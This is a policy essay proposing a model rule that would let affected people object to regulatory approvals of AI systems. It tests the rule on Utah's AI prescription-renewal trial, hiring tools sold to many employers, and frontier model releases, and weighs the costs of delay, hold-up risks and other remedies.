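1. **Approval.** An organization must obtain the authority's approval before using AI to make or substantially influence decisions about employment, credit, medical treatment or public benefits. A developer must obtain approval before releasing a model that exceeds published danger thresholds. Approval lasts two years. A new use, a new affected group, less human supervision or a marked drop in accuracy requires a new approval.
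2. **Notice.** The applicant publishes its evidence and a plain description of the system on the first day. It also notifies affected people through the channels it normally uses to reach them.
3. **Objectors.** Affected people, organizations that represent them, and local governments where the system will operate may object. A public advocate and approved expert organizations may object on behalf of people abroad or at future risk. Every organization states whom it consulted and who funds it.
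4. **Grounds.** An objection identifies a specific error, omission or likely harm and gives supporting evidence. The authority allows one correction and may combine similar objections.
5. **Evidence.** Objectors' experts may examine confidential and secret evidence under suitable safeguards. The authority publishes a summary of every secret finding on which it relies.
6. **Time.** Objectors have 30 days from the notice, and the authority decides within 90. It may extend this once, by 30 days. If it misses the deadline, either side may ask the tribunal to order a decision within 14 days.
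7. **Costs.** A fund financed by application fees advances part of the cost of objections that meet clause 4. It pays the remaining reasonable costs of objectors that contribute substantially to the decision.
8. **Remedies.** Objectors may seek refusal, or conditions that prevent, reveal or repair the alleged harm. The authority must approve any settlement, and objectors may receive no more than their reasonable costs.
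9. **Decision.** An independent panel decides disputed facts. The authority then answers each admitted objection in writing, and turns any commitments it relies on into enforceable conditions with deadlines.
10. **Appeal and reopening.** The applicant and any objector may appeal to an independent tribunal within 15 days. The approval stays in force unless the tribunal finds a serious risk of irreversible harm. Anyone entitled to object may ask the authority to reopen an approval at any time on the basis of important new evidence.

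## Testing the design on three AI decisions

No legislature has tried the model rule, but three decisions give an idea of how it would work: a state's approval of AI prescribing, the sale of a hiring tool to many employers, and the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). They differ in how easy the affected people are to find, whether an approval point exists, and how much harm a delay would do.

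### How to tell whether an objection helped

Whether an objection improves on what the regulator would have done alone depends on:

- **Harm:** whether fewer people suffer, or those who do get fuller compensation sooner
- **Information:** whether the regulator learns a relevant fact it did not have, such as a group of patients on whom nobody tested the system
- **Cost:** what all sides spend on the case, and what people lose while they wait

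The number of settlements is a poor measure, and so is their headline value. A rough calculation is more useful:

net benefit = (chance of success × harm prevented) − cost of the case − cost of waiting

Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year, and one in 1,000 causes a serious harm that costs someone $5,000. An objection that leads the company to halve that rate prevents 100 harms over a two-year approval, or $500,000 in losses. If the case costs $100,000 and the wait costs another $50,000, objections like this one pay off on average when at least 30 percent of them succeed.

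To estimate the value of funding objectors, a regulator could offer them advance funding in a random half of its cases, then compare the AI systems' error rates between the halves two years later.

### AI prescribing

People with no formal right to object have already objected to AI prescribing in Utah. The AI company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there in a trial in January 2026. On April 20, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the trial to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started, and warned that patients who renew a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

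The state refused the next day. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and the state could cancel the trial if it proved unsafe. Officials also told the board that it may issue such letters only through public meetings, but invited it to review the trial's data and comment on future proposals.

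Utah has since changed Doctronic's agreement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 renewals in total, but now it can do so for each group of drugs only after 250 renewals within that group. The state also removed two drugs from the list. It has not attributed these changes to the board's letter.

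The first change matters most for rarely used drugs. Suppose one group accounts for 2 percent of renewals, and the AI makes a serious error in one in 100 of them. Under the old rule, physicians would have checked about five renewals in that group before supervision loosened, and would have had a 5 percent chance of seeing an error. Checking 250 raises that chance to 92 percent.

Utah's process also has more approval points than the patient counts reported for Nolla's acne trial suggest. Doctronic needs the office's permission to move to lighter supervision, and a company that treats new conditions, as Nolla does, has to apply to advance. A trial's first term can last no more than 12 months, after which the state must decide whether to extend it. The model rule could attach to each of these decisions. Likely objectors include:

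| Objector | Likely request | Interest of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing board | Recent blood test results before the AI renews drugs that require them | Its members may lose paid visits |
| Patients' group | Access to records and a quick appeal to a physician | It may depend on health companies' grants |
| Pharmacists | A public count of the renewals they question | They may want payment for extra checks |

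Clause 3 of the model rule would leave out the most useful of these, the licensing board, so it should name such boards too.

Delaying a change of stage would cost Doctronic little, because the AI can keep working under the existing supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which summarizes data that journalists obtained from the state, reports 2,317 requests from January through September. At that rate, about 764 requests would arrive during a 90-day review. If a physician spends five minutes on each at $200 an hour, the delay would cost about $12,700, too little to make hold-up profitable. With a hundred times as many requests, it would cost about $1.3 million.

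Delaying the first launch is harder on patients. The company, quoted by Medical Economics (2026), argues that someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and cannot get an appointment for three weeks may skip doses and risk a stroke. The state could therefore let the fully supervised stage begin during the review and require the authority to resolve objections before supervision loosens.

The state also runs some risk of capture. The advisers listed in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, are mostly clinicians and academics, but they include a partner at an investment firm and the chief executive of a health company. That doesn't mean either has given biased advice. But with about 40 new proposals waiting, the state should publish any financial ties between its advisers and the applicants. Clause 3 would already require objectors to disclose their funding.

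### A hiring tool sold to many employers

The software company Workday told a federal court that its system had rejected about 1.1 billion job applications during the period covered by one lawsuit (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). A single employer may be unable to see an unfair pattern among so many applications.

Suppose a tool advances 20 percent of younger applicants and 16 percent of older ones. At an employer with 100 applicants in each group, chance typically moves the gap by about 5 percentage points, so nobody could tell that the tool was at fault. If the figures from 100 such employers were combined, chance would typically move the gap by only half a point, and the 4-point difference would stand out. The vendor may be the only party that can combine them.

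An objector's most valuable request would therefore be that the vendor publish combined results by age, sex, race and disability. A disability organization might also ask for another way to apply when a timed test puts some people at a disadvantage. Unions and civil rights groups are also plausible objectors.

In most places they would have no approval to contest. The model rule would create one, but in the wrong place, because clause 1 requires every employer to apply. If 10,000 employers used the tool and each review cost $20,000, the reviews would cost $200 million in total. A single $500,000 review of the vendor, plus a $200 form from each employer describing its settings, would cost $2.5 million. An employer would need its own review only if it changed the tool in a way that could affect the results.

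One approval for the whole product would also give objectors more leverage. Suppose 1,000 employers are waiting to buy the tool for $50,000 a year each. A 90-day delay would cost the vendor about $12.3 million in sales, while a single employer might lose only some staff time. A contested renewal would cost less if the tool could stay in use during the review.

Long before it applies, a vendor could pay a civil rights group to audit the tool, and the group might then hesitate to object. Clause 8 limits what objectors may receive in a settlement but would not cover an audit contract signed a year earlier. The funding disclosures would reveal that contract only if the group took part in the case, so the vendor should have to list its payments to such groups too.

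### The release of a frontier model

For a frontier model, the main problem is time. The US government gets up to 30 days with a model under its voluntary review, whereas the median bank merger that drew adverse comments took 108 days in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve.

The developer may not have 108 days before others catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a public closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The gap was 64 days when that open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out, and 93 days a month later, on December 3.

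The lead over open-weight models depends on the ability measured. Epoch AI puts the average overall gap since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap for cybersecurity skills, including hacking. The table uses Raschka's 93 days and the middle of Barry's range, about 195 days.

| Length of review | Share of the overall lead | Share of the cybersecurity lead |
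|---|---|---|
| 30 days: the US window | 32% | 15% |
| 90 days: the model rule's normal limit | 97% | 46% |
| 108 days: the median protested merger | 116% | 55% |
| 120 days: the model rule with an extension | 129% | 62% |

Suppose a developer finishes a model and an open-weight rival matches it 93 days later. If review takes 108 days, the developer's model would come out 15 days after the rival, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. The model rule's normal limit on review is only slightly shorter than the 93-day lead, so it does not solve the problem.

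These figures do not rule out a long review. If the danger is hacking, 108 days would give hospitals time to repair their systems, and an open-weight equivalent might still be 75 to 105 days away. The developer could let hospitals use the model for these repairs during the review. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a review could begin while the developer is still doing its own tests.

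But the money at stake would make hold-up very tempting. Suppose the model would earn an extra $5 billion a year. A 30-day wait would cost about $410 million, and a 108-day wait about $1.5 billion. An objector that could extend a 30-day review to 90 days would cost the developer about $820 million more, so the developer could pay it 1 percent of that, about $8 million, to drop its objection and still save about $810 million.

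The objector might be a hospital association that wants early security fixes, a utility worried about attacks on the power grid, or a public advocate acting for everyone else. The developer may give an objector something that is hard to recognize as a payment. For example, early access to the model is a sensible remedy for hospitals, but it is also a valuable benefit to the association if only its own members receive it. A rival developer might fund an objection just to keep the model off the market.

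A faster procedure could fit within 30 days:

1. On day 1, the authority gives the model and the test results to experts it has already approved, funded and cleared for security.
2. By day 10, they submit any objections, which must concern severe harm that nobody could reverse after release.
3. By day 25, an independent panel tests the disputed claims.
4. By day 30, the authority approves the model, attaches conditions or refuses.

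Most community groups could not prepare an objection in ten days. They could have more influence if the authority opened its tests and danger thresholds to objections once a year, when no release was waiting. A hospital group could then argue that the tests should include attacks on old medical equipment. If the authority agreed, the next developer would have to run those tests.

### The case for the right

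The argument for a right to object has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

**Outsiders know things that regulators miss.** The prescribing case offers good evidence for this. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, noticed that public materials did not show whether Doctronic's AI could see laboratory results. Some of the drugs it covers, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests for safe use. But the state had also consulted practicing clinicians before the launch and adopted many of their suggestions, so it might have found some problems without an objection.

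Rejected applicants know much less about a hiring tool than its vendor does, so the premise holds in that case mainly if the vendor has to share its data. Hospitals know which of their systems they cannot easily repair, but few outsiders know what a frontier model can do.

**Delay makes firms listen.** The medical board had no power to delay, and Utah rejected its main request within a day. But the state later gave a working group from the board a regular role in reviewing proposals, so a willing regulator may listen without pressure. Under the model rule, a delay would put modest pressure on a prescribing company, more on a hiring vendor and far too much on a frontier developer.

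**Representatives speak for the affected.** Physicians understand the medical risks to patients, but may value convenience less than a patient who cannot take time off work does. A patients' group can correct for this by asking its members what matters to them. Nobody can survey everyone a hiring tool has rejected, but objectors could consult a random sample of them if the vendor sent the invitations. A frontier model may affect almost everyone. An advocate can argue for public safety but cannot claim that the public chose the advocate's position.

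**Promises are kept.** Utah can end a prescribing trial at any time, and companies must report to it every month. This gives it more power to enforce promises than bank regulators have over a private community agreement. Conditions on hiring tools would need similar reports, because employers can change their settings after approval. A frontier developer can keep a promise about its own service, but if it publishes the model's weights, it can't control how others use them.

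Prescribing meets all four premises reasonably well. Hiring could meet them with compulsory data sharing and reports. The frontier case is weakest on representation and delay.

### The case against it

Opponents have four premises of their own:

| Premise | AI prescribing | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting hurts people who would benefit | Partly true before launch, mostly false at a change of stage | True if the tool is fairer than the recruiters it replaces | True, especially if defenders need the model |
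| Objectors will exploit delay | Unlikely at the trial's present size | Possible when one approval covers the whole product | Very likely without a strict time limit |
| Organized groups will crowd out the people affected | A risk if only physicians take part | A serious risk, because applicants are scattered | Almost unavoidable |
| Regulators could learn the same things more cheaply | Partly true, since Utah can consult its medical board | True of combined results, which a law could require | True of most technical tests |

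The last premise is the most damaging, because a regulator can get better information without giving anyone leverage. It can require data, hire experts and ask affected people what they have noticed. An objection is most useful when the regulator has a reason not to look for problems. For example, an office that promotes AI trials may not want to publish evidence that one is going badly.

Utah's case supports both sides. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that the health law scholar Michelle Mello criticized the state for having no plans for an independent evaluation after the launch. The state's presentation to the medical board lists such an evaluation as under way. It also lists Mello as an adviser, which suggests that critics who have no power to delay can still influence a regulator. But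 an adviser may find it harder than an outsider to object in public, and the state does not have to take the advice.

The results so far do not settle whether the state should have suspended the trial. In 13 renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. That is at least 2 percent if they reviewed only the renewals the AI completed, which numbered fewer than 600, but about 0.6 percent if they reviewed all 2,317 requests. Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with physicians and no adverse events. In its presentation, the state describes the disagreements as generally mild. Suspending the trial while a physician still approved every renewal would probably have prevented little harm, but keeping that supervision longer might have prevented more.

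### Other ways to protect the same people

A legislature does not have to choose a right to object. Four other tools could do part of the work:

| Tool | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability suit | Can pay the people harmed | Slow, and someone must trace the harm to the system | Prescribing errors |
| State attorney general | Can demand records and act without an approval point | Chooses its own cases and answers to voters | Hiring tools |
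| Publicly funded advocate | Can prepare in advance and see secret evidence | May avoid opposing the government that funds it | Frontier models |
| Citizens' panel | Can weigh public values without an applicant's money | Too slow and general for most individual cases | Standards for all three |

**Liability suits** over hiring tools have made some progress, but there is no final ruling yet. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court accepted that Workday could plausibly be acting as an agent of the employers that used them, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim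 Class Action* (2025).

The court issued another significant decision in June 2026, but it was not a final ruling on the merits, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Workday has argued, according to HR Dive, that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. If higher courts agreed, that law would offer applicants little help against a tool whose maker never meant to discriminate. Even a successful suit would be decided years after the rejections, although the threat of one may already push vendors to test their tools.

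A patient who suffers a stroke after a bad prescription renewal has a clearer injury than a rejected applicant, but may still struggle to recover damages. Mello said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts had not worked out liability for such errors, mostly because nobody had asked them to. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers report that Doctronic's terms cap damages and require individual arbitration. Utah's AI office replies that patients keep all their legal remedies and that its agreements bar companies from broadly disclaiming liability. A cap and an arbitration clause might satisfy that rule and still deter a patient from bringing a claim.

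**A state attorney general** could obtain a hiring vendor's records from many employers at once, which no individual applicant can do. The office could also seek an order changing the tool for everyone. But it may have more urgent cases, and applicants can't make it act. **A publicly funded advocate** would have a duty to look for such problems, and could keep cleared experts ready for a 30-day frontier review.

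A citizens' panel could consider how many wrongful rejections are acceptable in exchange for faster hiring, or how much convenience justifies a small risk from an automatic renewal. It could meet once a year to advise on the standards regulators apply to every case.

### A judgement on each decision

**The state should adopt the right for AI prescribing.** The evidence is strongest here, and the burden is small if the system keeps running under full supervision during the review. Objectors should be able to contest each move to lighter supervision, each extension and each significant addition to the drug list. This matters more as the program grows. In October, Utah approved three more trials that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Patients would still need malpractice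 claims to get compensation. If several years of objections never changed a decision or exposed an error, the state should drop the procedure and consult its medical board instead.

For **hiring tools**, a legislature should first make vendors publish combined results and fund attorneys general to investigate them. These steps would help even where nobody needs approval to use a tool. A right to object would then be useful at a vendor's first approval and at each renewal, because objectors could point to a measurable gap. Without the data, the right would mostly reward organizations that are good at making accusations, and the vendor would have little reason to take the accurate ones seriously.

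**The general public should not have the power to delay the release of frontier models.** Instead, a public advocate and a few approved expert organizations should be able to object within a fixed 30-day review, and everyone else should be able to contest the tests each year. Anyone with important new evidence should also be able to ask for a fresh review after release. The authority must still be able to refuse a model that could do catastrophic damage, even if a rival will catch up, because the extra months may give others time to prepare. A longer public procedure would make more sense if the lead over open-weight models grew, or if other countries held their developers to the same timetable.
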